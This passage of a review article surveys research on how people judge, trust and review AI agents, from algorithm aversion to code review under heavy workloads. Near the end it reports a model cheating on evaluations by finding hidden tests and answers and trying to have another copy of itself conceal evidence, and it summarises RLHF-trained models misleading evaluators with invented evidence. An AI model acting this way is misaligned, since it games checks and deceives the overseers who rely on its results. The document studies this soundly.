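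Knowing the total score did not fully make up for participants' dislike of the moves. Higher scores led to more copying, but a route that looked bad along the way needed a higher score to be copied as much as one that didn't. If AI agents tend to work in unfamiliar ways, people may discount their actions for this reason even when they don't know the agent is an AI. An experimenter who compared real human and AI trajectories could then mistake a reaction to unusual steps for a reaction to the AI label.

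*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* reports a more lasting effect with 1,155 participants, using larger networks and ten moves. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, while one who first accepted three losses of 50 could then collect seven rewards of 400, for a total of 2,650. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines trained on 1,000 networks filled three of the eight places in the first generation. Players in later generations chose their demonstrators from the previous generation and could see the candidates' average scores.

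In the first generation that could learn from machines, 90% of players chose to learn from one. In 9 of the 15 populations that had started with machines, at least one person in every later generation used the strategy well enough to score more than 2,000 points. The other six populations learned it but then lost it. Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, only one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Four generations after the machines, the populations that had started with them still scored about 229 points more on average than the all-human ones. Between 30% and 50% of their human players could also describe the strategy in writing, which means many were doing more than repeating moves.

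The researchers propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to spread and last. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, they must be able to learn it and pass it on, and its advantage must be easy to recognise. Their simulation supports the last condition, since adding machines had no lasting benefit when learners picked demonstrators at random instead of by score.

In this case, seeing results led people to copy more, because the demonstrator's high average score gave them a reason to follow moves that looked like mistakes. Similarly, a coding agent might have to break several passing tests before it can rebuild the loading code. A reviewer who judges each step by its own result would stop at the broken tests, but one who has seen many such jobs end well has a reason to keep reading.

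The machine's influence may have lasted longer in the later experiment because people could choose demonstrators by score. But the later experiment also used three machines instead of one, the machines were far better than the human players, and participants practised their demonstrator's moves on four networks. Neither experiment can show whether a visible "AI" label would have put people off. Players in the later experiment knew only that some demonstrators might be machines, and its researchers acknowledge that aversion to AI could affect adoption elsewhere.

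### Joint performance with and without feedback

People working with AI systems often have to decide whether to accept an answer without ever learning if it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others. These studies compared people alone, AI alone and the two working together. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 trials, with no practice or feedback. Participants were told the correct answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 studies.

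Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which is how much better the person and the AI performed together than the better of the two did alone. Synergy averaged 0.12 standard deviations in studies with feedback and −0.17 in studies without it, and neither average was clearly different from zero. The estimated advantage for studies with feedback was 0.34 (95% credible interval −0.01 to 0.69). The Bayes factor of 2.36 is weak evidence for a difference, and Berger and colleagues call it tentative.

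Feedback made more difference in experiments where the AI explained its answers. Synergy averaged 0.30 with both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 with explanations alone. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn to check them against the results. By the same reasoning, giving a reviewer more detail about what a coding agent did may not help much if they never find out whether its fixes worked.

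None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between studies. Those that gave feedback may also have used easier tasks, better-motivated participants or AI systems whose mistakes were easier to spot, and any of these could have improved joint performance even if feedback had no effect. Berger and colleagues added the characteristics that Vaccaro and others had recorded to their analysis, and the direction of the result stayed the same, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. With only 10 studies in one group, a few unusual ones could also account for much of the gap.

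Feedback could also improve joint performance through different kinds of learning. It might teach people to do the task better themselves, or it might teach them when the AI is likely to be wrong, which could raise the joint score even if they learned nothing about the task. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. Berger and colleagues separately examined three studies with trial-by-trial data and found that participants moved toward a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

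## What observers conclude about the agent itself

A reviewer who finds out whether each fix worked can use those results to judge the coding agent as well as the fixes. This judgment can go wrong in two ways. Knowing that the agent is an AI may change how much weight the reviewer gives to a success or failure. Or the reviewer may treat the agent's record exactly as they would a person's, and be misled because an AI's strengths and weaknesses don't go together the way a person's do.

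### Keeping score of people and algorithms

In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (2013), Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues scanned 25 adults while they bet on other agents' forecasts of an imaginary asset, whose price rose or fell on every trial. The agents were four people, each shown as a man's face, and four computer algorithms, each shown as an abstract image. Their forecasts were right between 30% and 70% of the time. Participants bet $1 for or against an agent's next forecast, then saw the forecast and what the price did. On other trials they predicted the price themselves. Betting against a bad forecaster paid as well as betting for a good one, so participants earned money by judging accurately, whether or not they trusted the agent.

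The model that best described their bets keeps a simple score. It starts with s = 1 and f = 1, adds 1 to s for each forecast the participant judges good, and adds 1 to f for each one they judge bad. The estimated ability is

m = s / (s + f)

and the chance of betting for the agent is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(m − 0.5)))

where β is how strongly the participant's bets follow the estimate.

Boorman and colleagues compared several models of what participants count as a good forecast. One uses only the result, and another uses only whether the agent's forecast agrees with what the participant would have predicted. The sequential model updates the agent's score twice, first for agreement and then for the result. It fitted best, with a value of 6,253 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The result-only model had a value of 6,531 and the agreement-only model 6,789.

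The table shows the estimate after an agent's first forecast. It was 0.50 beforehand.

| First forecast | Results alone | Sequential, participant agreed | Sequential, participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An agent gets no credit for being right when the participant disagreed with it. If reviewers judge coding agents this way, an agent's reputation won't improve when it chooses the loading fix against the reviewer's opinion and proves correct. Counting agreement was a mistake in this task, because each agent's accuracy was fixed and didn't depend on the participant's opinions. Doing so makes more sense when the reviewer is competent and the tests are unreliable, because the reviewer's opinion then adds information that the test result doesn't.

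Across all trials, participants responded to the records of people and algorithms in the same way. Boorman and colleagues found a difference only when they accounted for whether the participant had agreed with the forecast. A correct forecast gained a person more future bets if the participant had agreed with it, but gained an algorithm about the same number either way. Agreement also affected the response to errors differently for people and algorithms, and the overall interaction was significant (p < 0.01). The paper is inconsistent about which errors lost the algorithms more bets. Its abstract, discussion and fitted learning rates indicate wrong forecasts the participant had agreed with, but two sentences in the results indicate those the participant had disagreed with.

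Boorman and colleagues speculate that participants saw the human forecasters as more like themselves, and so sympathised more when those forecasters made choices they would have made too. This resembles the like-me hypothesis, but it concerns giving credit rather than copying. When forecasts were correct, participants treated the algorithms more fairly than the people, because their own agreement with a forecast should not have affected the credit they gave.

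The evidence is weak. Most of the separate comparisons between people and algorithms only just reached significance. Boorman and colleagues also had to infer agreement from a model of what the participant believed about the price, and that model predicted 80% of participants' own price forecasts. They had told participants that both the people and the algorithms varied in ability, which may have weakened any expectation that algorithms would be better.

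### After the algorithm makes a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) claim in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In most of their five studies, participants chose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Study 4 is closer to an overseer's situation because participants chose between a statistical model and another person.

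The 354 participants, mostly young adults at a university laboratory, read about forecasts that the model and another person had made of how well business students would do compared with their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true scores, some saw 15 of the person's, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whose next ten forecasts would determine their bonus, which paid $1 for each forecast within five points of the truth. Choosing the model was worth $1.79 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing the person.

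Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Afterwards, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| The person's forecasts | 3.28 | 2.79 |
| The model's forecasts | 2.86 | 3.01 |
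| Both | 2.87 | 2.97 |

In Study 4, seeing the model's forecasts significantly reduced confidence in the model, by about 0.43 points, and seeing another person's forecasts significantly reduced confidence in that person, by about 0.18. In the three other studies that made this comparison, the human forecaster was the participant, and seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. People may be more forgiving of themselves than of others, so Study 4 gives the fairer estimate of how knowing that a forecaster is a model affects confidence in it.

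Participants also started with more confidence in the model, so their confidence in it could fall further. On the competence account, the same mediocre record should lower a high opinion more than a low one. But that account doesn't easily explain the bottom row of the table. Participants who saw both sets of forecasts had no more confidence in the model than in the person, even though the model missed by 23 points on average and the person by 27. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

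Even so, the model and the person in Study 4 made different errors, so the label was not the only thing that differed between them. A model that misses by 23 points may look broken in a way that a person who misses by 27 does not. Herold and colleagues gave the AI and the human identical records. After mostly failures, their participants were more willing to count on the AI than on the human, the opposite of what algorithm aversion predicts. By contrast, Bogert and colleagues found that bad advice reduced the algorithm's influence slightly more than the crowd's.

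Dietvorst and colleagues had seen weaker results in some of their own earlier studies, so they repeated one of the five studies with 1,036 people online. Participants forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. As in the original study, seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it. The original result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though both studies compared the model only with the participant's own judgement.

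*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The paper also describes earlier research on matters of taste, in which people relied more on friends than on algorithms to recommend books, films and jokes.

These findings are compatible with Study 4, where people who had seen neither forecaster had more confidence in the model. People may start out trusting an algorithm more than a person, then lose that preference once they see the algorithm's errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) also describes the aversion as especially pronounced after people have seen an algorithm err. If so, whether an experiment finds appreciation or aversion depends partly on when it measures trust. An overseer may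 trust a coding agent too much when they first use it and too little after a week of seeing it make mistakes.

### An AI that seems more confident

An AI's initial advantage in perceived confidence can shrink even when it performs as well as a person. In Colombatto and Fleming's visual task, the gap was widest early in a block of trials and then narrowed. Observers may have been learning from the agent's behaviour, but after every 11 trials the experimenters also told them how far their confidence ratings were from the agent's actual confidence. Someone reviewing a coding agent seldom gets such feedback.

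People still judged the two agents differently after the narrowing. After 88 trials with each, participants in the first experiment rated the robot as more competent than the person by 0.70 standard deviations, and as more trustworthy by 0.33. In the third experiment, where the displays were identical apart from the label, the differences were 0.83 and 0.69. Participants therefore held different opinions of the agents even after a fairly long record of equal performance, although they had to judge for themselves whether most of the choices were right.

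People see the AI as more confident at least partly because they believe it is more accurate. In the experiment that compared two algorithms, an early lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy later made one seem 3.75 points more confident on a 100-point scale. In the same visual task, the human and AI labels had produced gaps of about 9 to 12 points. For beliefs about accuracy to explain those gaps fully, participants must have expected the AI to be far more accurate, or held that expectation more firmly than one they had formed over 44 trials. The comparison is rough because it is between experiments, but it remains possible that the label also makes an agent seem confident for other reasons.

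People took fast answers as a sign that the agent was confident, whether it was a human or a robot, and in the first experiment this effect was about a quarter stronger for the robot. People often hesitate when they are unsure, but a coding agent that writes a patch in seconds may be no surer of it than one that takes an hour. A reviewer who judges the agent by its speed is therefore using a cue learned from people.

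### Judging reliability without seeing results

Reviewers who never find out which answers were right have to judge an agent in other ways, most obviously by whether it agrees with them. Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, recorded electrical brain activity from 34 people as they judged 560 faces as real or AI-generated. Participants saw an AI partner's answer after each judgment and rated the AI's reliability after each block of trials, but they never learned the correct answers. The AI was a simulation that agreed with them on 75% of trials, regardless of what they had answered.

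When the AI disagreed with participants, their brains produced a sequence of responses similar to those that researchers have recorded when people see an automated system make an error. No one had told the participants that the AI was wrong. Roeder and colleagues suggest that participants treated disagreement as a violation of their expectations.

Changes in the reliability ratings were related to earlier activity, about 350 to 680 milliseconds before the AI's answer appeared and before participants had given their own. Roeder and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people judge the AI partly by how sure they felt themselves. The researchers had not chosen this time window in advance, and they describe the timing as surprising. The journal *eLife* called the study useful but its theoretical framework and experimental design incomplete. The study had no human partner for comparison, so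 it can't show that people judge only AIs this way. Boorman and colleagues' sequential model suggests that people judge other people by agreement too.

Some arithmetic shows when agreement is a useful guide. If the observer is right with probability a and the agent with probability b, and they make their mistakes independently, they agree on a two-way question with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

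A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate agent on 74% of questions, and with a 60% accurate agent on 56%. For this reviewer, frequent agreement is a reason to trust the agent. But a reviewer who is only guessing, and so is right half the time, will agree with any agent on 50% of questions, however accurate the agent is.

Participants in the face experiment were right about 50% of the time. An AI that agrees with such a person on 75% of trials, regardless of the truth, is also right 50% of the time, because it repeats their mistakes as often as their correct answers. Its agreement is therefore not a sign that it is reliable. Overseers face the same problem when they use an agent for work they can't do well themselves, which is when they most need to know how good it is.

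### Expecting an AI to be good at the same things as a person

Most reviewers have to guess how an agent will do on tasks they haven't seen it attempt. Vafa and co-authors have studied how people who see a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, answer one question predict how it will do on others. Dreyfuss and Raux have studied the expectation that tasks hard for humans will also be hard for an AI.

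These expectations work well for people because human abilities tend to go together. A programmer who can fix a bug that appears only when two processes run at the same time can nearly always correct a date format, but an AI may fix the bug and fail to correct the date format.

In an invented example, 70 of 100 human programmers can do a routine job and 20 can do a hard one. Of those 20, 19 can also do the routine job. An AI agent succeeds at 70% of routine jobs and 60% of hard ones, but its success at one kind doesn't help predict its success at the other.

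| What the reviewer has seen | What they want to know | Chance of success for a person | Chance of success for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the hard job | Will it manage the routine job? | 19/20 = 95% | 70% |
| Failure at the routine job | Will it manage the hard job? | 1/30 = 3% | 60% |

A reviewer who watches the AI solve the hard bug and judges it as they would a person will expect 5 of its next 100 routine fixes to be faulty, but 30 will be. If they had first seen it fail at a routine job, they would have stopped giving it hard ones, although it does most of those correctly. The reviewer reads each result accurately but wrongly assumes that the same abilities go together in the AI as in a person, and further results from the same kind of job won't reveal the mistake.

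The example shows how the error can arise, but not how often people make it. Colombatto and Fleming found some evidence that observers adjust human ideas of difficulty when they judge machines. Participants expected the agent to be more confident when a pattern was easier to see, but the effect was only about half as strong for a robot as for a person. The study tested this within a single visual task, so it does not show what people expect when an AI moves from a hard type of job to an easy one.

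### Reading human methods into a machine

People also generalise wrongly when they misunderstand how an agent succeeded. *Can you see how I learn?* collected observers' explanations of reinforcement-learning agents. In the first experiment, nine people talked aloud while they watched an agent learn to cross a grid. Their comments fell into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. In the second, 34 people watched a cleaning robot learn to cross a room without breaking vases, and a robot arm learn to push a box of medicine across a table.

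Observers followed the robots' progress well. Their ratings of how much each robot had learned rose over time, and they noticed which robot was ahead early on and which was ahead later. Their explanations were less reliable. In the first experiment, one inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, though nothing in its rewards concerned safety. In the second, people described robots that reasoned, remembered and divided the room into quadrants. Only eight statements attributed machine-learning methods to a robot, even though participants had just read an introduction to reinforcement learning.

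The questions may have encouraged this. In the first experiment, participants answered a question about what was going on in the agent's "brain", and in the second they answered direct questions about each of the four themes, including the robot's goals and knowledge. Neither experiment included an agent labelled as human, so the results can't show that people would have explained a person's behaviour differently.

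One observer said of a robot that "it has learned what furniture is". Such an explanation can lead to a wrong prediction. The cleaning robot learned a value for each move from each square of the room. After it had broken enough vases, the moves leading to the vases' squares had low values, so it went around them. An observer who sees several perfect runs might conclude that the robot recognises vases and expect it to avoid one placed on a square that used to be empty. But its values for that square have not changed, so it would drive straight into the vase.

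A coding agent's clean record can mislead a reviewer. An agent that has always handled missing postcodes correctly may understand why incomplete data causes crashes, or it may only have matched a familiar pattern. It is more likely to handle a missing phone number correctly if it understands the cause, but the reviewer can't tell whether it does from the postcode fixes alone.

Humanlike behaviour may make the more generous explanation easier to believe. In *Human or Agent*, Bliek, Cansev and Beckerle (2026) asked people to rate agents, some trained on recordings of human users, that played a video game or moved a robot along a wire. In the game, people trusted agents trained on expert human data more than other agents. They also trusted videos of beginners even though the beginners performed worse, though not all of these differences were significant. Trust did not always match rated performance,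 and Bliek and colleagues conclude that it depends partly on how humanlike the behaviour appears.

### Which errors a change of label would remove

If the reviewer read the same AI trajectory with a human name on it, some of these errors would disappear. They include the extra confidence that Colombatto and Fleming found, because their third experiment produced it by changing only the label, and most of the tendency to rate the AI as more competent after an equal record. The difference in the credit that Boorman and colleagues' participants gave for forecasts they agreed with would probably disappear too, though that study paired the label with a face or an abstract image. It is uncertain whether people would also forgive mistakes more readily, since the best evidence that they lose confidence in an AI faster comes from comparing forecasters with different records.

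Hiding the AI label to prevent other errors would leave the errors about vases and date formats in place, and could make them worse. Reviewers make these errors when they apply what is true of people to an agent whose abilities follow a different pattern, and a human name would give them even more reason to do that. Knowing that the agent is an AI helps if it prompts them to test routine jobs separately from hard ones.

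Judging an agent by how often it agrees with the observer doesn't depend on either cause. Participants in Boorman and colleagues' study judged both people and algorithms this way. This way of judging is most misleading when the observer knows least about the task.

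## Whether the findings carry over to reviewing AI agents at work

In most experiments so far, people watched short, simple choices and then faced similar ones themselves. Reviewing an AI agent at work differs in at least four ways, and each could change how much knowing the agent is an AI affects what the reviewer learns.

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps to change the loading code, whereas a participant in a bandit game sees one choice between two patterns. Reviewers who skim those steps have to fill the gaps with general expectations about whoever did the work, which should enlarge the effect of the AI label. If they read closely, they see far more of the agent's behaviour than a laboratory participant does, and this should gradually outweigh what the label led them to expect.

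The reviewer may also be less skilled than the agent. A reviewer who can't judge a fix has to rely mostly on reputation, so the label should again matter more, as it did for the hard photographs in Bogert and colleagues' experiments. If reviewers think AIs are good at the task, they are more likely to trust the agent too much than to show an action discount.

Reviewers often have to wait to see the results of an agent's work. A fault in the loading code may not show up until months after the reviewer approved the code. Since results would correct a mistaken first impression, a delay should make the label's effect last longer, even if the effect is no stronger at the start.

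Finally, the reviewer judges the work without having to copy it, which should shrink any effect that comes from likeness. In Zhou and colleagues' empathy experiments, the label affected participants' own feelings but had no detectable effect on their predictions, and judging whether a fix will work is closer to predicting than to copying someone's habits. But if the label works through beliefs about competence, it should affect a reviewer's verdict as much as it affects copying.

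### How many errors reviewers catch

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on reviewing trajectories. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

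In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could follow its written steps, its screenshots and the live browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

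In the second study, participants judged answers the agent had already produced. They had the full trajectory and one of three summaries of it.

| Summary | What it emphasised | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The order of the agent's main actions | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | The answer, with a short account of the process and links to evidence | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
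| Specification | Whether the answer met the task's requirements, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

People who approved a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. A sensible plan is some evidence that the answer is correct, but the agent can still make mistakes in carrying it out, and the flowchart made such mistakes easy to miss. The comparison between summaries is rough because each came with different tasks.

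The third study tested a new display that linked the specification to the steps of the trajectory. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. Judging from the reported accuracy and confidence figures, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the difference came entirely from correct answers rejected with the old one. The new display cut the average time from 271 to 230 seconds when participants caught an error, but it raised their confidence in the wrong answer from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale when they missed one.

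In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), confidence was also a poor guide to how well participants found defects. The 36 participants oversaw agents on several tasks. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, but the share of defects they found varied widely. They tested the agents' work and looked at the results, but did not carry out the particular check needed to reveal a silent defect (a fault that causes no visible failure). They also sometimes misread the evidence they had.

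Other studies have focused on tools for reading trajectories. *AgentStepper* (2026) gave some of its 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates a tool for stepping through a coding agent's work, and the others raw logs. *AgentGUI* (2026) had eight people answer questions about long research trajectories using two different displays. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), six Microsoft employees looked for errors in two runs that had already failed, so they didn't have to decide whether anything was wrong, which reviewers usually must do.

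These tool studies and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments compared ways of displaying an agent's work. They did not compare an agent's work with a person's, so they can't show whether people would have caught more errors in a human colleague's work. Each participant also reviewed only a handful of trajectories, too few to show whether they would improve with practice.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who introduced and who caught each error in three real experiments that a human ran with a team of AI agents. The human caught 12% of the errors made by one group of agents in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The agents caught many of the other errors. The increase could reflect the human learning with practice, but the agents' role also grew after the first experiment.

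### The same code under different labels

Studies of code review come closer to isolating the effect of the author's identity, although reviewers see only the finished code, not the steps that produced it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. Randomly assigned labels described the author as a junior or principal engineer who had or had not used AI.

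The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author. Its estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). When reviewers were told the author was a principal engineer rather than a junior one, they rated the author's competence 0.18 higher and the identical code 0.15 higher.

The competence account predicts the seniority effect, which also shows that the experiment could detect a label's influence. But the AI label could have been more prominent. It was part of a short message accompanying the code, and Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant had noticed it. Reviewers mentioned AI unprompted in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the AI label and in 7 of 236 on code without it, so at least some noticed the label.

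Earlier studies did find a penalty for using AI. Butler and colleagues describe research by Gai and others at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty was 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who hadn't adopted AI and only 0.02 among those who had. Of the Microsoft engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code. They may have learned from experience what AI-assisted code is usually like, or just become used to it. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

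In both studies, the label described a person who had used AI as a tool and who remained responsible for the code. An overseer of an autonomous agent has no human author to rely on. Huang and others did test a fully autonomous machine, and found that engineers rejected patches (small code changes) more often when the label said a machine had written them. But that study predates large language models, so its participants would have had a very different idea of what a machine could do.

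Labelling code as AI-written can also change how long reviewers look at it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed code that people had written before the AI coding tools of 2021 came into use. Some segments were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at these segments for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex, but the distance their eyes jumped between points, a measure of how closely they were reading, did not change.

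The label also highlighted the code and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it, so the mention of AI may not have been the only reason for the extra attention. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not score how many of them participants found, so it is unclear whether looking longer helped.

They also cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and others, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. The reviewers could have done this because they discount a machine's actions but still trust results, or simply because they think tests are the quickest way to check a machine's work.

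### Blaming the wrong decision

Relying on results is harder when one result follows many decisions. Suppose a coding agent makes five design decisions, one of them bad, and the program fails a month later. If the reviewer applies the earlier outcome rule to all five, with a learning rate of 0.2, the value of each falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The four good decisions lose as much value as the bad one, so even an accurate result turns the reviewer away from good decisions, as an unlucky test failure can.

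In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem with a naval battle game. They analysed results from 26 people who played video games. Each player had five aircraft to send out over seven one-minute steps, either to defend their own aircraft carrier or to attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to send for defence, and another recommended how many to send for attack. Players saw a final score at the end of each of the six games.

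Players scored best when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks affected the score less, but after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and left their defence unchanged. They were much less likely to make that switch after a good game (p = 0.002).

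Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. This is reasonable, but the experiment did not measure blame directly. The researchers collected players' explanations but did not analyse them, so they cannot rule out that a player who attacked later was holding aircraft back for defence rather than rejecting the attack adviser's judgement. The best strategy was only the highest-scoring one in these games and was not proven optimal.

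The experiment had no condition with immediate feedback, so it can't show that the delay caused the mistake. Players could see a running score during each game, and some games were harder than others, which made the final score a noisy measure of how well they had chosen. Both advisers were AIs, so the experiment doesn't test whether it matters if an adviser is a person or an AI. If one adviser had been a person, players might have blamed whichever adviser they already trusted less. Late results would then strengthen their original belief instead of correcting it.

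### When a good result misleads

Results can mislead even when they arrive immediately and clearly come from one agent. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

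On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored its cheating attempts.

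| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. The passing score is the same in every row, so under the outcome rule a reviewer learns the same thing whether the agent solved the problem or found the expected answer in a hidden file.

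Collecting more results doesn't solve this. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 30 by cheating and fails the other 20. A reviewer who sees only the results will expect it to succeed 80% of the time, while one who also reads the trajectories and recognises every case of cheating will expect 50%. Reviewers will be especially likely to accept the higher figure if they assume that an agent that can pass a hard test can also do the job, as a person usually could.

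Process review works only if the cheating is visible in the trajectory. METR found it reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had picked up relevant incidents, but it warned that if future models show much less of this behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection. In the incidents OpenAI reported, the model sometimes tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

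Earlier research showed how training against people's checks can weaken those checks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve. In one experiment, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated these checks by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

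After this training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the trained model's programs were partly wrong and still passed every test the student wrote. They were also less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people check for.

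Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when 35 freelance evaluators had three minutes to judge answers about a long passage. With one type of model training, the share of wrong answers the evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With another, which used people's general preferences about chatbots' replies, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that hid reasoning errors.

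Those models were small even in 2024, and the evaluators saw only the finished program or argument. In 2026, METR found that a much more capable model looked for the hidden tests and answers, a more direct way to get a good score than writing programs that happen to satisfy weak tests. *Looks Fine to Me*, also from 2026, suggests that people still choose checks that miss the important fault, even when they oversee an agent's work rather than just a finished answer.

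### The cost of reviewing both process and results

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that testers can't list every possible sequence of actions in advance. Some actions are hard or impossible to reverse, so noticing an error from its result may be too late to help. The paper therefore calls for people to assess agents while the agents are working.

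Reviewing the process alone isn't enough either. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted wrong answers because the plan looked sensible. Reviewing the process and reviewing the output can each catch errors the other misses. In the X-ray experiments, the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the outputs made physical and scientific sense.

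The difficulty is finding time to review the agents' work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

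| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of pull requests also rose sharply, the number without human review grew about ninefold, if the percentages and the volume start from the same period. Most of the reviewers' extra work was approving pull requests without comment.

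He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that many defects don't lead to a reversal, and that reversals can't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. A reviewer who sees only these figures, or only passing tests, can't tell whether the code will cause trouble in two years.

The fall in human review seems to have had more to do with workload than with who wrote the code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those attributed to AI were about as likely as the others to be reviewed by a human. The AI-attributed pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion and drew about 9% more comments. These comparisons are correlational and don't establish that AI caused the differences, because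 the company may have used AI for different kinds of changes than those made without it.

Results from open-source software are less consistent. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared pull requests within the same projects and found that most AI-generated ones received no review, while human-written ones were more likely to be reviewed only by people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI pull requests, but the gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and others of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. None of these studies changed only whether the code was labeled as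 AI-generated, so differences in the code or its authors could explain the results.

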